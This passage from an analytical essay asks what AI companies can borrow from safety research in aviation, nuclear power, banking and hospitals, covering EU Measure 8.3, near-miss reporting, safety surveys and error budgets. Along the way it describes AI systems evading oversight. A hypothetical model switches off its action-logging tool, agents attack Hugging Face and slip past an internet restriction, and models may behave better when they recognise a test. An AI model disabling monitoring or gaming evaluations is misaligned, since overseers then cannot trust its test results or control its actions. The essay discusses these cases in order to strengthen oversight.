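| Tone from the top | "setting the tone for a healthy systemic risk culture from the top" |
| Accountability | No matching sign, but Measure 8.1 assigns responsibilities |
| Effective communication and challenge | "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions" |
| Incentives | "setting incentives" that discourage excessive risk-taking |

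The third indicator was only "effective challenge" in the consultation draft, the Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013). The final version added "communication", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014). The EU measure has both words, so its drafters probably worked from the final guidance or from a later text that copied it.

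The EU's next two signs, staff surveys and active reporting channels, also have a precedent in banking. The 2013 draft suggested that supervisors ask how a bank assesses its own culture, and gave employee surveys and internal reporting as examples. The last two signs, informing workers of the whistleblower policy and not retaliating against them, come more from whistleblower law.

Some of this may have originally come to the banks from safety research. The draft recommended outside directors with experience in industries that need a sound risk culture, and named health care and nuclear energy. It also expected boards to review failures and near failures of risk culture, at their own bank and elsewhere. LSE's *Influencing risk culture change processes in financial institutions* mentions later research comparing risk culture in finance with safety culture in high-risk sectors such as airlines.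 Safety research may therefore have influenced the EU measure indirectly, although the measure's wording does not show it.

Measure 8.3 is modelled on banking, which affects what it calls for. A bank makes money by taking risks, so its board decides how much risk to accept, and a sound culture keeps staff within that limit. The INSAG-4 panel wanted nuclear safety issues to come first. Measure 8.3 is closer to the banking approach, since it calls for the people responsible for systemic risk to take a "reasoned and balanced approach" and for incentives that discourage *excessive* risk-taking. Elsewhere the chapter is stricter, because a company must judge the risk acceptable before it goes ahead. An employee who thinks a launch is too dangerous will therefore find more support in that requirement than in the passage about culture.

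Bank supervisors also assess a bank's culture themselves, whereas Measure 8.3 of the EU code leaves this to the AI companies that sign it, which survey their own employees. The Financial Stability Board expected supervisors to form their own view through continuing contact with a bank's staff and directors. The Board warned in its draft that banks might otherwise treat culture as an exercise in compliance.

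The banking guidance also came with little evidence that improving risk culture prevents disasters. The 2013 draft stated that failures of risk culture "are often considered" a root cause of the financial crisis. By April 2014, the Financial Stability Board (2014) was calling them a root cause without qualification, though its announcement included no new measurements.

### Translating safety research for alignment

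Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, argued that most AI researchers show that a system can do something, whereas alignment researchers have to show that it will not do something, even in conditions they have not tested. A model may also hide its behaviour during the tests. A score of 99.9 per cent is usually good, but Navaie considered the 0.1 per cent of failures more important.

He took lessons from several fields and adapted each one:

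- Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie did not copy the number, because alignment researchers lack accident statistics and a complete list of ways to fail. He kept the principle that worse possible outcomes demand stronger evidence.
- Nuclear regulators require several layers of defence and repeated checks of the assumptions behind a safety case. Navaie asked researchers to keep a register of their assumptions, known gaps and possible failures, and to update it.
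- Drug companies publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. Navaie proposed four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can show their evidence to vetted outsiders without publishing dangerous details or trade secrets.
- The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people at NASA had grown used to warning signs before the *Challenger* disaster because nothing had yet gone wrong. Navaie wanted independent critics to attack every major safety claim by default.

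These ideas are part of a code of eight principles, whose requirements grow with the stakes. A researcher with an early hypothesis needs only to label it as conjecture, record the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a company uses to justify a launch must normally meet all eight principles. If researchers want to withhold something dangerous, a committee that includes an outsider must sign the decision and set a date or condition for reviewing it.

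Navaie also checked ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or limitations in some detail. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28 per cent, and nobody else has yet checked how he classified them. He presents the figures as a pilot for a study of at least thirty papers. The code also needs work, because its eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in one part of the paper and "decision relevance" in another, with different requirements.

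The code applies to the evidence behind a claim, not to the company that relies on it. If OpenAI had followed it in 2024, outsiders might have learned more about Saunders's complaint of hurried testing. Following it would not have given Leike's team more computing power or settled who could delay a launch. Even this case, the most explicit borrowing from safety research, takes more from engineers' standards of proof than from how aircraft carrier crews work together.

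### Practices that rarely appear

The Berkeley researchers, Reason and the INSAG-4 panel described many working habits, including four that they emphasized but that rarely appear in the statements and rules about AI companies.

*Near-miss reporting* is a small part of the EU chapter. A near miss can oblige a company to review its safety framework, but the company must report only serious incidents to regulators. It includes near misses as background in those reports if it finds a pattern of them connected with the incident. SB 53 also sets up incident reporting, according to METR, but neither rule creates a routine in which staff report small failures and colleagues at other companies learn from them. In 2018, Dietterich had proposed watching for near misses.

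*Just culture* is rarer still. The Right to Warn principles, SB 53 and Measure 8.3 protect people who report a danger, but not an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a test. Under the EU chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protects the company, which can still dismiss the engineer. OpenAI's leaders came closest in October 2026, when they promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes, but they did so while defending three dismissals whose grounds they would not explain.

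A few writers discussed *deference to front-line expertise* before 2024. Dietterich recommended it, and Arnold considered it but had doubts. The later rules let experts give their views but not make the decision, and none of them lets a junior employee stop a launch or a training run.

Drills have received less emphasis. OpenAI gave them lower priority in 2025. Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare for a long pause but did not propose that staff rehearse one. That omission has looked more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI took nine days to recognize its part in the Hugging Face attack.

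### An odd result two days before launch

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. Two days before a company plans to launch a model, a junior researcher notices that in one of 200 test runs the model switched off a tool that records its actions. She cannot reproduce the behavior and does not know whether the model or the test is at fault.

On an aircraft carrier, a sailor who saw a danger on deck would stop operations first and explain afterwards. A company that copied this rule would let the researcher suspend the launch. Roberts found that routine decisions on carriers still followed the hierarchy, so with two days available the company might instead expect her to go to a manager, who would put safety ahead of the schedule. Either way, the people who know the test and the model best would investigate and continue to consider several explanations. They would record the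 result even if it proved harmless, and nobody would punish her for a false alarm.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would let her take her concern anonymously to the board, a regulator or a suitable independent organization. She would not have to show that anyone had broken the law, and the company could not retaliate. But nobody would have to investigate before Thursday. Anonymity might even slow an investigation, since investigators would want to question the person who saw the result, and only a few people may have run that test. If the anonymous process failed, she could publish confidential evidence, though probably after the launch.

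Measure 8.3 would help her earlier than the Right to Warn principles would, if the company showed all seven signs of a healthy risk culture. She would know the safety framework and the reporting channel, and could challenge the decision to launch. The company would act on her report "appropriately", which the chapter's glossary defines as doing what is suitable and necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk. She could argue that this means waiting. Her managers could answer that one unexplained run in 200 does not justify a delay, and the measure does not specify whose view prevails.

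She could also go to the authorities. Under the measure, it is a good sign if a company does not retaliate against someone who gives the authorities information she reasonably believes to be true. She can truthfully report what happened in the test run, though she cannot yet claim the model is dangerous. The company would not have to report the result as a serious incident, because nothing has gone wrong outside the test.

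The approaches therefore differ most in what happens while a result remains unexplained. In HRO practice, the launch is delayed until someone explains the result. Under the Right to Warn principles and Measure 8.3, the launch goes ahead unless the researcher persuades someone with the power to stop it.

If she finds on Wednesday that her own coding mistake caused the result, a company with a just culture would thank her for saying so and check whether other tests contain the same mistake. The Right to Warn principles and Measure 8.3 protect her when she raises a concern about risk, but neither covers how the company should treat her for the mistake.

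## Whether lessons from nuclear plants and aviation fit AI companies

AI companies may have had good reasons to borrow so little from research on organizational safety. Researchers in that field still disagree about why some organizations that do hazardous work have so few accidents. AI companies also differ from nuclear plants and flight decks in ways that could make some of the recommended habits useless.

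### The dispute over high-reliability research

Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators don't expect or see. Tight coupling means that each event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene.

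Perrow did not think better management could solve this. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, and he doubted that one organization could provide both. Extra safety devices could make matters worse, because each adds parts that may interact with the rest. He wanted governments to abandon nuclear power.

The Berkeley researchers believed they had seen carrier crews combine central control with improvisation. Scott Sagan tested their view against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, even in a case that had seemed hard for Perrow because no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably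 a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. A wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

A safety device had nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air by mistake, much as Perrow would have predicted. Sagan also found that military organizations often played down such events to protect their reputations, which made it harder to learn from them. He concluded that the history supported Perrow more than the Berkeley group.

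Todd La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good management makes accidents impossible. They had described how a few organizations performed unusually well, and he thought their work complemented Perrow's. A supporter of high-reliability organizations (HROs) could add that the officer at Volk Field did what such an organization trains people to do. Evidence seems unlikely to settle the dispute, because Perrow's followers can say after any number of safe years that the accident has yet to come, and HRO researchers can say that an organization that had an accident had stopped being reliable.

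Nancy Leveson and three colleagues criticized both sides in 2009, arguing that reliability is not the same as safety. A reliable part meets its specification, while a safe system avoids harm, and a system can have either property without the other. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its leg sensors gave a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines. Neither the sensors nor the software had broken, but the designers had missed how the two would interact.

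Leveson and her colleagues also thought the HRO researchers had chosen fairly easy cases, with stable technology and loose coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. But Karlene Roberts, one of the HRO researchers, had described aircraft carriers as both complex and tightly coupled, so the two groups disagreed about what kind of system the HRO researchers had studied.

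An AI company has both loose and tight coupling. Its managers can postpone a launch for weeks, which gives them more slack than a reactor operator has during an emergency. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days before OpenAI knew they were involved. Managers partly control how tight the coupling is, since they decide how many agents run at once, what those agents can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Perrow and Leveson would both examine those choices before asking how alert the staff are.

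### What safety surveys predict

Even without a settled theory, companies could benefit from this research if they could measure and improve their safety culture. The usual measure is a safety climate survey. In *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018) list five earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and add their own, based on 120 samples and 81,213 people. They consider it beyond serious doubt that climate scores predict safety behaviour and accidents.

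Workplaces with better safety climate scores tend to have fewer injuries, but the link is modest. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke, who found a correlation of −0.33 between climate scores and injuries that happened after the survey, and −0.22 for injuries that happened before it. Squaring these figures shows that climate scores accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in later injuries and about 5 per cent in earlier ones.

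Clarke had combined studies of individuals' opinions with studies of views shared by whole groups. When Beus and colleagues separated the two, they found that injuries predicted a group's later climate score better than the score predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt may well rate management lower, so a low score can result from past accidents as well as warn of future ones.

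Survey design also affected the results. Some questionnaires asked how dangerous the job was, which inflated the link between survey scores and injuries, since firefighters face danger under any management. The link weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. How committed staff thought managers were to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries, which fits Ron Westrum's claim that a workforce responds to whatever preoccupies its leaders.

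All these figures depend on injury records, and a US government audit suggested that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites a finding by Probst and colleagues that people report fewer of their accidents where the safety climate is poor. Workplaces with a poor climate then look safer than they are, so the true link between climate and injuries may be stronger than the measured one. But another factor, such as a shortage of money, could cause both a poor climate and more injuries. According to *Enhancing hospital safety*, researchers have not definitively established that a better climate improves safety.

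The larger difficulty for AI companies is that most of these studies count ordinary injuries such as falls and cuts, and a good record on small accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of a large one. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, managers were aboard to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss work.

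A survey cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it could still help an AI company find out whether staff would report a strange test result or challenge a launch date. Jiang and colleagues found that questions written for one industry predicted safety behaviour better than general questions did, but were no better at predicting accidents and injuries. The companies that must survey staff under the EU code would therefore do well to ask about test results and access to models, as well as whether "safety matters here".

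### Hospitals that copied the carriers

Hospitals have tried harder than almost any other organizations to adopt high-reliability practices. In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, Arnold cited a claim that a hospital programme had cut serious safety events to zero over nine years, but doubted it. The claim is based on *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018), a study of Genesis Health System in the United States. Its abstract describes only "a steady drop" in these events, and AHRQ's summary likewise reports a decline.

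Genesis introduced seven measures: safety rounds, oversight teams, short daily meetings called huddles, safety coaches, awards for "good catches", training and a "red rule". In hospitals, a red rule is one so important that work stops if anyone breaks it, which resembles the deck sailor's right to suspend flights. Staff entered unusual events in a database. Risk specialists, the safety officer and the chief medical officer investigated them, and a committee from several departments then assessed each one.

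Genesis counted an event as serious if a lapse from the accepted standard of care reached the patient and caused more than minor temporary harm. ASHRM (2014), the American society of health care risk managers, counts only severe harm or death, so Genesis set itself the harder target. But the hospital's own staff judged what the accepted standard was and how much harm followed. Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman (2022), in *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children’s Hospitals*, point out that hospitals have no standard way to compare their rates.

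Cropper and colleagues also had no control group. They plotted events against the dates of each measure and argued that the parallel changes "highly suggest" success. Medicine changed in many other ways over those nine years, so a hospital without the programme might have improved too. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies published between 2016 and 2025 but did not grade their quality. The table lists three of these alongside Genesis.

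| Setting | Compared with | Serious safety events |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Health System | Its own earlier years | A steady drop over nine years |
| 32 US children's hospitals | Their own earlier rate | Fell by 32 per cent in three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days |
| One US veterans' hospital | Its own earlier rate | No significant change |
| 18 US veterans' facilities | 121 other veterans' facilities | No significant difference |

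The best comparison found no effect on serious events, though these are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a real but moderate benefit. Culture did improve at the 18 facilities, where staff scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points, against 3.25 elsewhere. Scores for "just culture" rose slightly there but fell at the other facilities. Staff also reported more safety events. Adverse events rose a little, which could mean more harm or only more honest reporting, an ambiguity Amy Edmondson also found among nurses.

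Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 children's hospitals. Those with higher safety culture scores had less serious harm, but the overall score for high-reliability practices had no clear relation to harm. Hospitals have shown that managers can change what staff say and report within a few years. The evidence that this prevents the worst outcomes is much weaker, even though hospitals see far more patients than an AI company has launches.

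### "Culture is not an operating system"

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Joshua Kroll of the US Naval Postgraduate School and three colleagues give one reason why such programmes can disappoint. They warn that culture is "not an operating system", building on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture as something to install. On this view, an organization's culture grows out of its history and its distribution of power. It affects which actions staff regard as legitimate, but staff still have to carry them out.

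The AUC in the title is the area under a curve, a common score for how well a model sorts cases into the right classes. The rest of the title comes from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which Ralph Nader complained that carmakers blamed drivers and roads for deaths that better cars could have prevented. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers similarly concentrate on a model's scores and neglect the organization that uses it.

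They describe six conditions that preceded earlier disasters and that they also see in AI: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that a system is safe if its parts are safe, and pushing responsibility onto users. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that revealed a dangerous exposure to rising interest rates. The bank, which had not committed itself to acting on the result, changed the assumptions in its model instead of its investments and collapsed about two and a half years later.

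The most useful point for AI companies is that being allowed to raise a concern is different from agreeing beforehand that a certain kind of concern will decide the matter. Without that agreement, staff have to argue the case again each time, usually against a deadline. The paper applies the same test to official critics. In experiments with teams, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the objections were a formality. A critic needs independence, information, protection and some influence over the decision.

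Kroll and colleagues rely mainly on histories of disasters, so hindsight weakens their evidence, as it does Reason's examples. Many companies hurry and suppress bad news without causing a disaster. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to test whether much of the documentation now popular in AI makes anyone safer.

### Rare disasters and few repetitions

An aircraft carrier's crew knows within seconds whether a landing went well, but an AI company may not learn for years that it misjudged a danger, or may learn it only when disaster happens. Suppose a company has launched 12 frontier models without a catastrophe and each launch carried the same risk. With 95 per cent confidence, this record rules out only a risk above about 22 per cent per launch. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million launches without a catastrophe.

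A clean record is therefore almost no evidence of safety here, and staff cannot develop an aircraft carrier crew's instinct for trouble from so few cases. Near-miss reporting and drills still apply because they do not require a disaster. An agent that gets past an internet restriction and contacts a chatbot does little harm, but investigators can ask which barrier failed and what a more capable agent would have done. Companies learn less from near misses about dangers that come without small warnings, and they cannot know in advance which dangers those are.

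Research also lacks the routine that makes anomalies stand out. A deck crew reacts to anything unusual, but researchers run experiments because they don't know the results, so strict operating procedures would suit exploratory work badly. Much of an AI company's work is routine, though, such as building sandboxes, granting access to models and repeating the same tests on each new version. Having a second person check the configuration, as carrier crews do, might have caught the mistake that let Anthropic's models reach real organizations.

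*Unsafe at any AUC* offers a precedent from the technology industry. Large internet services change constantly but rarely fail, partly because of a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds the limit, its developers hold back new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review.

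An AI company could set a similar limit on unexplained results in safety tests, which would have settled the case of the junior researcher two days before launch. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure, and outages hurt the company that causes them, so its executives have their own reasons to keep the promise. No company can set an acceptable number of catastrophes, and outsiders would suffer most of the harm from one.

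### Disagreement about the hazard

Nuclear engineers can calculate the conditions under which a chain reaction runs out of control, but alignment researchers do not agree on whether advanced AI would resist its developers, what the early signs would look like or how likely disaster is. Without a comparable way to calculate risk, an AI company cannot copy aviation's numerical targets for acceptable risk. Deferring to expertise is also harder, as Arnold noticed, because people disagree about who the experts are.

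Leveson's method, called STAMP, avoids some of this difficulty because it does not need probabilities. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and map who can control each part of the system and what information those people get back. They then search the map for paths to a loss. Analysts could apply this method to the July breach without a theory of the agents' goals, and the map would show that OpenAI's staff could stop the agents but received no information connecting the attack to their test.

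Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP works as well for systems whose behaviour comes from training instead of written instructions. They also warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. Their choice of losses is open to challenge, because they reject discussion of existential risk as a distraction from harms that AI already causes, and an analyst who leaves loss of control off the list will not look for ways it could happen. The method allows a company to include both present harms and loss of control.

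### Growth and competition

Frontier companies add staff and replace their models quickly, which seems to make it hard to build habits that take years to form. Aircraft carriers kept their standards despite rapid turnover, through constant training and overlapping jobs. But their arresting gear stayed much the same, so experienced sailors could teach newcomers a task they had performed thousands of times. Experienced staff at an AI company may never have worked with a system like the newest one. Training in how to report problems, check work and stop it will stay useful longer than training in the quirks of a particular model.

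Competition is the harder objection, because cutting safety margins is an easy way to save time when a project runs late. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 after the Navy had cut safety work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner. Investigators never agreed on why it sank, so the case is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Boeing's 737 MAX is a stronger example. Boeing argued that a new control system was safe because a military tanker already used a similar one, but the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots.

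Yet airlines became very safe while competing fiercely. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI companies could copy this without slowing down. A right to stop work is harder to maintain, because managers may honour it only until a rival announces a launch. Companies would have to commit to it in advance, and would probably need a regulator to hold competitors to the same rule. Airlines had such a regulator, and passengers could see when an aircraft crashed.

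### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a reactor valve, an AI model might behave better because it is being inspected, as Robinson warned when he left OpenAI. Volkswagen set a well-known precedent in industry when it sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test ended. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

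Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them, and they could have explained it. An AI model could learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it. This undermines layered checks. If three independent tests each miss a dangerous tendency once in a hundred times, all three will miss it only once in a million. But if all three depend on the model behaving the same way whether or not it is watched, they may fail together, in which case the second and third add almost nothing.

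Passing more tests of the same kind is therefore a weak defence. Monitoring in ordinary use still works, for the same reason road tests worked on the cars, and so do barriers that hold regardless of what the model intends. Companies also need alignment research like the work Leike's team was doing, because no practice from aviation reveals what a model has learned to conceal.

### Learning from release

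These differences bear on iterative deployment, which Altman defended and Robinson attacked. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for this method in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that people discover most hazards by trying things on a small scale and correcting what goes wrong. A rule that forbids any trial without proof of safety also prevents the discoveries that would make later trials safer.

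OpenAI applied similar reasoning to AI in 2023, when it argued that gradual release gives the public and governments time to adapt. Testers cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do. Holding systems back may also leave society to face a very capable system without having had experience with weaker ones. These arguments are good when somebody notices an error, the damage is limited and the lesson still applies to the next model.

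The main argument against applying these lessons to AI companies is that a single failure may be irreversible. Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization include avoiding trial and error for this reason. If, for illustration, each release carried a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one over 50 releases would be about 40 per cent. If the lessons of each release halved the risk of the next, the total would stay below 2 per cent. If each new model were also twice as dangerous as the last, the two effects would cancel out and the total would return to about 40 per cent. The dispute is largely about whether companies learn faster than the danger grows, and nobody has measured either rate.

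Aircraft makers also learn in small steps, but they start with wind tunnels and simulators and carry passengers only at the end. An AI company could likewise give a new agent wider access only after it has behaved well with less, and stop whenever a result surprises the testers.

When physicists started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi had a colleague pull out the last control rod a little at a time, and at each step he compared the measured radiation with his prediction. He could approach the dangerous point gradually because he could calculate where it was. AI developers can predict some of a larger model's test scores, but they cannot yet calculate when it will become able to escape their control. They can also take small steps and be ready to stop, but they would have much less assurance that the next step is safe.
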